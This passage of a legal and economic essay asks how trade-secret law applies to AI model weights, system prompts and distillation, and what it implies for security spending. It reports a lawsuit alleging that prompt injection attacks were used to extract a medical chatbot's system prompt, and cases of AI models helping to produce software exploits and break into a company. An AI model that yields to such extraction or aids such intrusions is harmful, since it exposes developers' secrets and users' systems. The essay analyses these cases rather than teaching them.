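Goldberg was only predicting what Texas courts would do, but his decision soon influenced the law of nearly every state. The official comments to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act of 1979 cite it for two points. The first is that otherwise lawful conduct can be improper in the circumstances. Their example, which a Thomson Reuters article on web scraping (2024) calls the most famous one, is an aerial survey of a competitor's plant during construction. The second is that owners need not take extreme and unduly expensive steps against flagrant industrial espionage.

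The same comments say that people may properly learn a secret by observing something on public display. They don't explain how to tell a public display from a half-built plant that anyone can see from the air. The difference is probably that DuPont had not invited anyone to look.

Congress used different wording in 2016. The definition of improper means in the U.S. Code (2021) excludes reverse engineering, independent discovery and "any other lawful means of acquisition". The Christophers, who said their flight was lawful, would have quoted the last phrase.

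The phrase is circular, however, because if trade-secret law forbids spying on a competitor from the air, the flight is not a lawful way to acquire a trade secret, even if the flight itself is legal. The statute also lists espionage as an improper means, and the word ordinarily covers secret photography whether or not the photographer trespasses. A court would probably still rule for DuPont, but a defendant now has a better argument under the federal statute than the Christophers had in 1970. A trade secret's owner could avoid this argument by also suing under state law, since the federal statute leaves state trade-secret claims in place.

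The Supreme Court addressed a related question in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). Without a warrant, the Environmental Protection Agency had hired a commercial photographer to photograph Dow's 2,000-acre plant in Michigan from as low as 1,200 feet. The Court held, five to four, that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable government searches. Dow argued that trade-secret law would have stopped a competitor from taking such photographs. Chief Justice Burger replied that this was irrelevant because the agency wanted to regulate Dow, not to compete with it.

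*Dow* therefore did not overturn *Christopher*. It shows that a company may be able to keep competitors from looking at its plant even when the Constitution does not stop the government from doing so. Burger also suggested that the government might need a warrant to use highly sophisticated equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellites.

Lemley wrote in 2008 that one might reasonably doubt whether looking at DuPont's plant on Google Earth would be illegal today, and used the example to show that standards of commercial morality change with time. A simpler reason for doubt is that if anyone can look up the picture, whatever it reveals may no longer be secret, however the viewer behaves. If a rival paid a satellite company to photograph one building site every morning, that would be much closer to what the Christophers did.

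### The aeroplane and the bot

The most important recent use of *Christopher* involves life insurance. Compulife Software keeps an encrypted database of insurers' rates, some of which it receives before the public does. It licenses software that uses the database, and anyone can get individual quotes for free on its website. Competitors had a bot, a program that sends automated requests, collect every possible quote for one postal code in New York and another in Florida. Compulife put the total at more than 43 million quotes.

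The case went to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. That court split off from the Fifth Circuit in 1981 and still treats Fifth Circuit decisions from before the split as binding, so Goldberg's opinion was binding precedent. In 2020 it held that free access to single quotes did not settle whether copying millions was proper. According to 43(B)log's *Compulife Software* (2020), a law blog post on the ruling, the court thought a person looking up quotes by hand would probably never be using improper means. But a bot that took "an otherwise infeasible amount of data" might be, just as aerial photography might be when a secret is visible from above. The court left that question to a new trial.

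Compulife won that trial and the next appeal. In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, Brasher (2024) compared the defendants' "deceptive behavior" with the Christophers' photography and upheld about $184,000 in compensation plus twice that in punitive damages. He stressed that scraping can be legitimate and that much of the internet depends on it. But the defendants had gone further by copying the order of Compulife's code so that their bot could extract the quotes.

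This distinction is rather weak, since any program that requests data from a server has to format its requests the way the server expects. The scale of the copying and the lies that one defendant told to obtain Compulife's software seem to be better reasons for the result. McCarthy (2020), in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, criticised the earlier ruling as the first by a federal appeals court in more than five years to expand scrapers' liability. IPWatchdog's *‘Improper Means’* (2020) called that ruling "very dubious" in its subtitle.

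Brasher also repeated Goldberg's broadest rule, that taking a secret without permission is misappropriation whenever the owner "is taking reasonable precautions". If courts follow this literally, liability will depend almost entirely on whether the owner's precautions were reasonable.

The court required little precaution from Compulife. The defendants pointed out that the company had let one licensee use the software for years without signing a licence, given David Rutstein access after he falsely claimed in an email to work with a licensee, and put no limit on how many quotes a visitor could request. Brasher conceded that the company perhaps should have used a second check on users' identity. But he thought its encryption and licensing were enough, and he quoted the 2020 ruling that a method of spying may be improper "even if the trade-secret owner took no measures" against it.

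### Reasonable measures for model weights

No ruling in these cases concerned model weights, so what follows is an inference from them. It is fairly clear that weights can be a trade secret. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a law firm's analysis, says the weights of leading models "comfortably" meet the definition, and cites *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI*, a 2025 article by the law professor Camilla Hrdy. This is a lawyer's opinion and does not bind any court. xAI's suit against OpenAI over source code and former staff did not test whether weights qualify either. A federal judge dismissed it in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself encouraged theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

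An AI developer's position is in some ways like Rockwell's. To serve millions of users, it has to copy the weights onto many machines, often in another company's data centres. Its researchers also need access so they can test and improve the model. Posner held that an owner can give a secret to a limited number of outsiders for a particular purpose without losing protection, so storing weights with a cloud provider under a confidentiality agreement should be acceptable.

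Each of Rockwell's drawings described one part, so a careless engineer could lose only a little of what the company knew, whereas a single copy of the weights contains the whole model. Controls on copying are therefore worth more to an AI developer than they were to Rockwell, and a court applying Posner's test could reasonably expect stricter ones.

A developer that limits access to the weights, encrypts stored copies, records who makes new copies and requires staff and contractors to keep the weights secret would probably satisfy the requirement, or at least have a good chance of getting its case to a jury. A developer that left the weights on an unprotected server would probably not satisfy it. Neither *Rockwell* nor *Compulife* suggests that a company must be able to keep out a foreign intelligence service before it can sue a competitor that bribes one of its engineers.

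### Does it matter that the developer saw the attack coming?

DuPont apparently did not expect anyone to photograph its plant from an aeroplane. But if an AI developer has publicly warned that foreign states are likely to try to steal its weights, a defendant could cite that warning to argue that a company that knows about a serious threat and does little to stop it has not taken reasonable measures.

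Posner's test shows when this argument would succeed. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model is worth $2 billion to its developer, and that isolating the weights from the company's other systems would cost $50 million and halve the risk of theft. If the risk is 1%, isolation would reduce the expected loss by $10 million, which is less than it costs. If the developer has said the risk is 10%, the reduction would be $100 million by its own estimate, and the developer would have trouble explaining to a jury why it didn't isolate the weights.

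But a warning about a very capable attacker may also mean the precaution would not work. If attackers could usually get around the isolation, so that it removed only a twentieth of the 10% risk, it would again save $10 million on average. The developer could then say it had expected the attack but had no affordable way to stop it.

Goldberg's wording doesn't clearly settle whether an owner who foresaw an attack is still protected. He wrote that the law must protect companies from espionage that "could not have been reasonably anticipated or prevented". In ordinary English this means espionage that the owner could neither foresee nor stop, which would exclude a developer that had issued a warning. But a few lines later he listed "the unanticipated, the undetectable, or the unpreventable" as alternatives, so an owner that expected an attack could still be protected if it couldn't detect or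 prevent the attack.

The second version makes more sense given Goldberg's concern about cost. Foreseeing a flight would show that the risk was real, which would make a roof a better investment, but it would not make the roof less expensive. The comment in the Uniform Act also supports this reading, since it excuses owners from extreme expense whether or not they expected the espionage.

Punishing developers for candid warnings would also be unwise. DEV had argued that Rockwell should lose protection for its secret drawings because it had marked other drawings confidential when they weren't. Posner rejected the argument partly because accepting it would put owners on a "razor's edge", where they could lose by marking too much or too little. A developer would be in a similar position if a court treated its warnings as an admission of carelessness. Its lawyers would tell it to stop publishing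 them, which wouldn't make the weights any safer.

Posner's reasons for requiring precautions also give courts little cause to demand strict ones for model weights. A competitor found with an exact copy of a closed model is unlikely to have obtained it honestly, so the developer's precautions add little to the evidence. The developer doesn't need to show a large security budget to prove that the weights are valuable. And as long as nobody has published the weights, the thief had no public copy to use instead, so damages would not be a windfall.

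### A chatbot that gives away its instructions

Courts have had an opportunity to consider a different AI secret, the system prompt. These are the written instructions a developer gives a model to control how it answers users, who normally don't see them. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for medical professionals, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical for extracting the chatbot's system prompt.

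OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). Pathway then allegedly carried out dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, messages written to make a model ignore its restrictions. In June, Pathway asked the judge to dismiss the suit. According to an article on JD Supra, it argued that OpenEvidence had not shown access to any non-public information, and that prompting a chatbot through a public interface was lawful reverse engineering.

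The allegation of impersonation was the strongest part of OpenEvidence's case, since misrepresentation is on the federal list of improper means. The alleged impersonation also resembles the lie told to Compulife. Pathway had a better argument about secrecy. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm discussing a related OpenEvidence suit, asks whether information can still be a trade secret if a model freely provides it. The answer should depend on how easy the information was to get. If any user could get the prompt by asking, it was hardly secret, but if it took a long series of deliberate attacks, the prompt was more like DuPont's equipment, which people could see only by flying over it.

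The court never decided, because OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025, after Pathway was bought by Doximity, which OpenEvidence was suing over similar claims. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that the dismissal was without prejudice, meaning that OpenEvidence could bring the claims again, and that it planned to do so in the Doximity case. OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, soon afterwards. In the remaining case, Doximity had already asked the judge to dismiss the claims, and the two companies were still litigating in late November, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025).

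Hrdy, who teaches at Rutgers, told a reporter that the Pathway suit was exactly the kind of case she had been expecting. She added that nobody yet knew what AI companies would regard as their most valuable secrets, or how hard these would be to reverse engineer. A system prompt is much easier to extract than weights because it is text that a model can repeat word for word.

### Is distillation more like reverse engineering or the aeroplane?

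Beck Reed Riden considers distillation a harder legal question than theft of the weights, because it is unclear whether a model's answers to its users can be trade secrets.

Posner noted in *Rockwell* that *Christopher* permits reverse engineering but doesn't explain why it differs from aerial photography. He suggested that reverse engineering uses technical skills that society wants to encourage, and that people should have a right to take apart a product they have bought. Distillation fits the first reason quite well, since the distiller must choose the questions, pay for the computing and train its own model. It fits the second less well, because a customer who pays to send questions to a model doesn't own the model as the buyer of a printing press owns the press.

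*Compulife* is the best precedent for a developer that wants to stop distillation. As in distillation, a competitor used automated requests to gather far more than any person could by hand, from a service that freely answered each request. A developer could argue that a million answers together reveal something that no single answer does. It could add that Compulife won without limiting how many quotes a visitor could request.

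But Compulife's competitors were copying pieces of an existing database, and with enough quotes they could rebuild part of it. A model's answers are not pieces of its weights, so the developer would have to say what secret the distiller had acquired. "How our model behaves" is a weak answer when the developer sells that behaviour to the public, since DuPont did not sell access to its building site.

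An honest customer that distils a model through its own account is therefore closer to an engineer taking apart a rival's product. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false names to get around a ban is closer to the Christophers, and closer still to Compulife's competitors. Even then, the developer has to prove both that the means were improper and that the answers were secret, and the lies would establish only the first.

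A developer can forbid distillation in its terms of service, but that might not give it a trade-secret claim. Lemley reports that courts disagree about whether companies can use contracts to ban reverse engineering that copyright law permits. He would generally not let companies contract around the limits of trade-secret law, at least if they want trade-secret remedies. On his view, a customer who broke the terms might owe damages for breach of contract but would not be liable for misappropriating a trade secret.

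Whatever courts decide about distillation, their rulings should not give a defence to someone who copied the weights. In its guidance for prosecutors, the Justice Department explains that a defendant can't escape by claiming that reverse engineering could have revealed the secret, because what matters is how the defendant actually got it. A company caught with stolen weights could therefore not defend itself by saying that it might have trained a similar model on the original model's answers.

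## Would the threat of legal action let AI developers guard their weights less?

DuPont could leave its building site uncovered if people like the Christophers were afraid of a lawsuit. An AI developer can similarly spend less on guarding its weights only if the people likely to steal them are afraid of one too. Applying the argument to weights is again an inference, and the answer depends on the thief, because an engineer living in California and a foreign intelligence officer have very different reasons to worry about an American court. For the threat to work against either, the developer has to notice the theft, find out who did it and get the thief before a court, and the court must then take away more than the thief gained.

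### Five classes of attacker

The usual way of classifying these thieves comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organisation RAND (2024) based partly on interviews with 32 experts. RAND ranked attacks by the skill and resources behind them:

1. Amateur attempts.
2. Professionals looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by states and other organisations with strong hacking abilities.
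5. The top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Each class of attacker can do everything the classes below it can. RAND then defined five security levels to match, so a developer at level 3 should be able to keep out criminal syndicates but not a capable state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to spell out level 5, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

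RAND sorted attackers by capability rather than by what they could lose in court. Its third class therefore includes both a disgruntled employee, who has a salary and a home within reach of the police, and a gang on another continent that may have neither. RAND also examined 38 ways of stealing weights and judged that eight were probably feasible only for the top two classes.

In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Faisal adds that Anthropic, in its own August risk report, called its security for its more capable models inadequate and said that its protections did not extend to sophisticated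 insiders or to states using newly discovered software flaws.

Anthropic had already drawn a similar line in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and aimed its security for the weights at non-state threats. In May 2026, it wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had built a prototype and planned to start running models in isolated environments soon.

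So at least one developer is adding safeguards in a country with fairly strong trade-secret law. This is only weak evidence against the argument that such law saves wasteful precautions, because weights have also become more valuable, and owners should guard more valuable secrets more heavily under any law.

### An engineer at Google

The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by an insider who did not take model weights. From May 2022 to April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential information about its AI technology to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and later founded his own company. In December 2023, less than two weeks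 before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer. The authorities arrested him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft.

A federal judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August 2026, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* explains that the judge found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, but upheld his conviction for theft, calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding was appealing in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The longest possible sentence for any one count is now 10 years instead of 15, which is still a lot to risk for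 a start-up.

Prosecutors knew who had taken the files, and a court could send him to prison, so most of the conditions for deterrence were met. However, the arrest came 22 months after he began copying. And if he was disorganised and feeble, his case isn't evidence of how often organised thieves escape.

Weights may be harder to take unnoticed than documents. RAND points out that a leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor, and that most work with a model does not require free access to the whole file. But RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

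An engineer who steals weights and plans to stay in the United States risks prison and the loss of a well-paid career. The risk is smaller for an engineer who has already arranged a job and a home abroad, as long as he leaves before anyone checks the logs.

### Suing a competitor

It is harder to make a competitor pay for trade secrets that a new employee brought with them. xAI's suit against OpenAI failed because xAI could not tie OpenAI itself to the alleged theft by Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026). xAI had already revised its complaint once (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case with prejudice on 15 June 2026, so xAI can't file the same claims again (Chen, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*,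 2026). xAI had also sued Li himself in 2025. The claim against him is easier to make, but no engineer could pay what a leading model is worth.

A case about weights would probably go differently from one about ideas that engineers carry in their heads, where it is often impossible to tell which ideas a new employer has used. A company running an exact copy of a competitor's model could hardly have acquired it unknowingly. Several of its staff would also know, and any of them might report it. The developer's main difficulty would be noticing the copying, since the company could study the weights privately and never offer the model to the public.

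A large American developer also has little reason to risk stealing weights. It has its own models, so stolen weights might put it only a few months ahead, and it has offices, customers and bank accounts that a court can reach. Legal penalties probably deter nearly all such companies, but trade-secret law accounts for only part of this deterrence. The Christophers may have broken no other law, whereas breaking into a competitor's computers would be a crime even without trade-secret law.

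### A judgment against a foreign company

Motorola's suit against Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, is the best guide to what an American owner can recover from a company abroad. After struggling to develop its own radios, Hytera hired three Motorola engineers, who downloaded thousands of files before leaving Motorola, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024). Hytera then sold radios that were functionally indistinguishable from Motorola's. Motorola sued in 2017 and won before a jury. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Chicago, ruled on the appeal on 2 July 2024.

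The court held that the Defend Trade Secrets Act can apply to conduct abroad, relying on a section that covers such conduct if "an act in furtherance of the offense" took place in the United States (Faegre Drinker, *Seventh Circuit Confirms Extraterritorial Reach of the Defend Trade Secrets Act*). This was the first appellate ruling on the question, and it let Motorola recover damages on Hytera's sales worldwide (Maynard Nexsen, *Court Rules Federal Trade Secrets Law Applies to Conduct and Sales*, 2024). Copying weights from a data centre in Texas looks like an act in the United States, though a thief who did it from abroad could dispute where he had acted.

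Other courts may not follow the ruling. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Hytera Communications (2025) argued that the section extends only to criminal "offenses", not to private lawsuits. *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit’s Motorola Decision* (2024), published on Transnational Litigation Blog, expresses surprise at how easily the court applied a criminal provision to civil law. The decision does not bind courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

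The court upheld Motorola's $407 million award against Hytera, and Taft's *Federal Court Says Trade Secrets Protections Do Not Stop at the Border* suggests that the ruling could help deter foreign companies. An award of that size should worry any company that sells in the United States, but it can be hard to collect. Two Hytera subsidiaries that Motorola had sued went into bankruptcy before the appeal. An American court can seize property in the United States and block sales there, but a trade-secret owner who wants money held in China has to persuade a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. A Chinese AI company with no American customers would therefore have much less to lose than Hytera.

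On 19 October 2026 the US State Department also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, including his company and a venture-capital firm (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. This could hurt a fund that wants American investors, but would probably have little effect on one that raises its money at home.

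Foreign companies can also use distillation instead of stealing weights. In September 2026, three US security agencies said that China-based companies were using distillation on leading American models (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic has publicly accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, among others, of copying its models (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026). A moderate penalty may be enough to deter a company from a break-in if it can get much of what it wants through distillation, but the same penalty may be too small if distillation stops working.

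### Criminals and the open internet

A criminal group might steal weights to sell them or demand a ransom. Its members already risk prison for hacking and extortion, and they closely match Lichtman's description of hackers as hard to identify, often abroad and rarely able to pay a judgment.

Such a group need not be large. In September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They were not thieves, and breaking into a company is not the same as copying its weights. But if three people can get in, so can a gang too poor to be worth suing.

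A thief who posts the weights online also destroys the remedy an owner usually wants most, an injunction. This is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and it mainly binds the parties to the case. A court can order a competitor to delete its copy of a model and fine it for disobeying, but such an order is no use against thousands of unknown people around the world who have downloaded the file. By then the weights have also lost their trade-secret protection. As far as anyone knows, the Christophers gave their sixteen photographs to a single client, so an order against that client could still have protected DuPont.

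RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A leak is not necessarily a theft, which may be why Bengio and colleagues later knew of no confirmed case of stolen weights. Both companies were known for releasing weights themselves, so they probably lost less than the developer of a closed model would.

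### Foreign governments

Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, American courts can't hear a suit against a foreign state unless one of the Act's exceptions applies, and espionage fits them badly. The exception for commercial activity depends on the nature of the act, not its purpose, and spying is something governments do, even when they spy on a business. In *Broidy Capital Management v. Qatar* (2020), the appeals court that covers California held that Qatar was immune from a businessman's suit over the alleged hacking of his computers. Even if an owner won, most of the state's property would be safe from seizure.

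Prosecutors can charge individual officers instead. In 2014 they charged five members of the Chinese military with hacking American companies, but none has stood trial. They did convict Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain aviation secrets. Belgian police arrested him when he travelled to Belgium in 2018, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. An officer who hacks from his own country and stays there avoids the risk of such an arrest.

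The developer might not know its weights had been stolen. RAND writes that most operations by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national-security experts said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The cost of spying also does little to discourage a state, which can use the same tools against many targets and so spends far less on one more theft than a company starting from nothing would.

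Most of the responses under discussion do not involve the courts. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies have been hiring people from US intelligence. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies should be required to do a lot more (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of leading developers as a national-security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

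### How much saving is left

In the earlier example of a $100 million secret, the owner spent $11.5 million on guards when the law deterred nobody. On that curve, the owner saves about $3.5 million each time the undeterred share, d, halves. The owner would save about $8 million if the law cut d from 1 to 0.2, but only about $0.5 million if it cut d to 0.9.

The value of d depends on who the thieves are. The table compares two developers, using invented figures. It assumes that legal penalties remove 80% of the risk from employees and domestic rivals, 40% of the risk from foreign companies, and none of the risk from criminal groups or states.

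| Source of the theft risk | Portion the law removes | Developer facing mainly states | Developer facing mainly insiders and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 80% | 5% | 40% |
| Domestic rivals | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Foreign companies | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Criminal groups | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| States | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| **Undeterred share (d)** | | **0.9** | **0.44** |
| **Saving on guards** | | **$0.5 million** | **$4.1 million** |

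The law deters each kind of thief to the same degree in both columns. It saves the first developer very little because employees and companies account for so little of that developer's risk. A developer could save the full $8 million only if states and criminals made up no more than a fifth of its risk and the law deterred practically everyone else.

On this curve, the saving does not grow with the value of the weights. If the weights are worth $2 billion, the developer spends about $26.5 million without a legal deterrent and $26 million when d is 0.9, so it still saves only $0.5 million, which is now 2% of its security budget.

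### Guards that stop everyone

The example exaggerates the saving because it treats guards as equally good at stopping every thief. Security strong enough to stop a state will usually stop a rival company too, so a developer that builds it saves little when the law deters the rival.

Suppose that, without guards, there is a 25% chance that a rival steals a $100 million secret and a 25% chance that a state does, and that only one of them can succeed. Each $1 million spent on guards cuts the rival's remaining chance by about 45% but the state's by only 18%. The owner does best by spending $8.5 million. This leaves the state with a 4.5% chance of success and the rival with less than 0.2%.

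If the law deters the rival completely, it removes half the original risk. But the owner still needs almost all its guards against the state, so spending falls by only $0.5 million, to $8 million. If the guards had worked equally well against both thieves, removing half the risk would have saved $3.5 million.

This reasoning assumes that the owner in the example is trying to stop the state. If no guard the owner could afford would have any effect on a state, the owner would spend $4.5 million, all of it to stop the rival, and a law that deterred the rival would save the whole amount. Developers at or near level 3 are closer to this situation, because they have built most of their security to stop criminals and insiders, some of whom the law can deter. The saving would shrink if developers moved up to levels 4 and 5.

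Trade-secret law could save a developer a fair amount on security as long as the developer isn't trying to guard against theft by states. Whether it should try depends on what a state could do with the weights.

### What the law can still deter

The table probably understates what the law can do about states, because a foreign intelligence service may need help from inside the company. The attack methods RAND lists include recruiting and pressuring staff, and the law can reach an employee who helps even though the foreign state is immune. Suppose a fifth of the risk from states depends on an employee's help, and the law deters 80% of those employees. For the developer facing mainly states, d then falls from 0.9 to about 0.77, and the saving more than doubles, from $0.5 million to $1.3 million, though it is still small.

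The law may also be more useful for protecting what researchers know than for protecting weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied the techniques that developers use to improve their models. Some of these can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, so locking up files is not enough. Protecting them from the most capable states could require isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Lemley hoped trade-secret law would make restrictions much like these unnecessary. A developer that fears only a competitor could let its researchers talk more freely and rely on the threat of a lawsuit, but one that fears a state may have to impose the restrictions anyway.

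Legal remedies can also encourage a developer to look for thefts. To sue, it needs records of who copied what. If it reports the theft, investigators can search homes and question witnesses in ways that a company can't. In Ding's case, investigations by the Justice Department and the FBI led to the sanctions as well as the prosecution. In this respect the law complements a developer's security rather than replacing it, and a developer might respond to stronger law by spending more on monitoring, even if it spent less on keeping thieves out.

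The developer might also keep quiet about the theft. A lawsuit would reveal the breach to customers and investors, and the defendant would probably argue that the developer's precautions were poor. If the thief were a foreign state, the developer would face this embarrassment with almost no chance of compensation. The *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from June 2026, includes the unauthorised copying of a model's weights in its definition of a "critical safety incident" (Anthropic, 2026). A duty to report such incidents would apply even when a lawsuit was not worthwhile.

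## Would guarding model weights be wasteful in the way DuPont's roof would have been?

A roof over the Beaumont site would have protected DuPont's profits and done little for anybody else. If a competitor had learned the process, DuPont would have lost sales, but methanol buyers might have paid less. External harm, H, is the net harm a theft does to everyone except the owner. In DuPont's case, H was probably negative if we ignore the effect on future research, which is why the roof looks wasteful.

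If model weights are stolen, society might lose far more than the owner does, because people could use the model to hurt others who have no stake in the developer's profits. No published work seems to have added this harm to the 1991 model, so the calculations below are again an inference.

### Who would gain from a stolen model?

People already do useful things with models whose weights are public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), written by an advocate of open models, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone. In September, by Mozilla's count, the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a common index, at 60% of the price. A leaked frontier model might push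 prices down further, as a second producer would have done for methanol.

But theft spreads fewer of these benefits than an open release does. A foreign intelligence service that keeps its copy to itself doesn't lower prices for anyone. A hospital would probably hesitate to run a model it knew was stolen, but a criminal would not. The farmers need a model that fits on a phone, while the most valuable weights need a data centre to run.

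The best recent evidence of harm concerns hacking. Software makers often publish the repaired code for a security flaw before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the repair and work out the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser. Each attack cost about $1,000. One could let an attacker copy files from the computer of anyone who visited a particular web page.

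*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) considers what would have happened if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April, when Anthropic announced the model and warned about its hacking ability. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, had replied that the world would have been more or less fine. He thought GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level of ability, and more than a month after its release he could see little public sign of change. He thought a leak would have increased the number of attacks by speeding up a change that was already coming.

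A wave of disclosures of serious software flaws followed, which people in the field called "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by his argument, but he admitted he was nervous about it and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The Firefox attacker, for instance, still has to get people to visit the page.

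The release of GLM-5.3 is the closest thing to a test of Lambert's claim, but it probably understates the harm an April leak would have done. Before the release, defenders had months to find and repair flaws with the help of closed models, and a leak in April would have taken that head start away. Hacking is also only one kind of misuse, and the quiet month after the release isn't evidence about weapons. But if Lambert is right that a leak mostly brings forward harm that would have come anyway, H covers only the extra harm done in the meantime.

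### Adding the harm to the calculation

In the earlier example of a $100 million secret, each $1 million spent on guards cut the remaining risk by about 18%. Now suppose a theft would also do $900 million of harm to other people (H = 900, in millions of dollars). This figure is invented, like the others.

The owner takes no account of H. As before, it stops spending when the chance of theft, p, reaches 5%. Society loses $1 billion from a theft, ten times as much as the owner, so another $1 million on guards is worth $200 million × p. That falls to $1 million only when p is 0.5%. The best spending for society, in millions of dollars, is:

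x = 5 × ln[d × (L + H) ÷ 10]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and x is zero if the formula gives a negative number. Leaving H out gives the owner's choice.

| | No legal deterrent (d = 1) | Legal deterrent (d = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's spending on guards | $11.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Best spending for society | $23 million | $15 million |
| Gap | $11.5 million | $11.5 million |
| Chance of theft at the owner's spending | 5% | 5% |
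| Chance of theft at the best spending | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Expected external harm at the owner's spending | $45 million | $45 million |

The law still saves about $8 million, whether the owner or society sets the budget, so part of the wasteful-precautions argument holds even when theft is very harmful. But the law doesn't narrow the gap between the two budgets, because society wants the risk to be a tenth of what the owner accepts, and on this curve a tenfold cut in risk costs $11.5 million wherever it starts. The law also doesn't benefit other people here, because the owner cuts back on guards until the chance of theft is 5% again.

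The result is worse when the precaution is all-or-nothing. In the roof example, legal protection led the owner to leave the site open, which raised the chance of theft from 1% to 10%. This makes the owner $1 million better off, but if H is $900 million, it raises the expected harm to everyone else from $9 million to $90 million. Better legal protection would therefore leave society $80 million worse off.

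The law can also reduce the expected external harm. On the second curve in the earlier example, it reduced the chance of theft from about 7% to 3%, which would cut that harm from about $64 million to $28 million.

If H is negative, the owner spends too much. In the earlier case, everyone else gains $70 million from the theft, so H is −70. Without a legal deterrent, society would do best if the owner spent about $5.5 million, but the owner spends $11.5 million. When d is 0.2, society would do best with no guards, so all $3.5 million the owner spends is wasted. This is roughly DuPont's position, and here the law does reduce the waste.

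Nobody choosing a security budget knows what H will be, so they should use its average. If someone thinks a theft has a 90% chance of bringing others a $70 million gain and a 10% chance of doing $10 billion of harm, the average is a harm of $937 million. That person thinks a theft would probably benefit others, but should still want about $23 million spent on guards if the law deters nobody. If the chance of the $10 billion harm is only 0.1%, the average is a gain of about $60 million, and most of the spending on guards would be wasteful. Disagreement about the usual effect of a theft therefore matters less than disagreement about the chance of a very bad outcome.

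### How long would stolen weights matter?

Once anyone can download an equally good model, a stolen one lets people do little harm that they couldn't already do. The time until such a model is available therefore affects the harm to others as well as the developer's loss.

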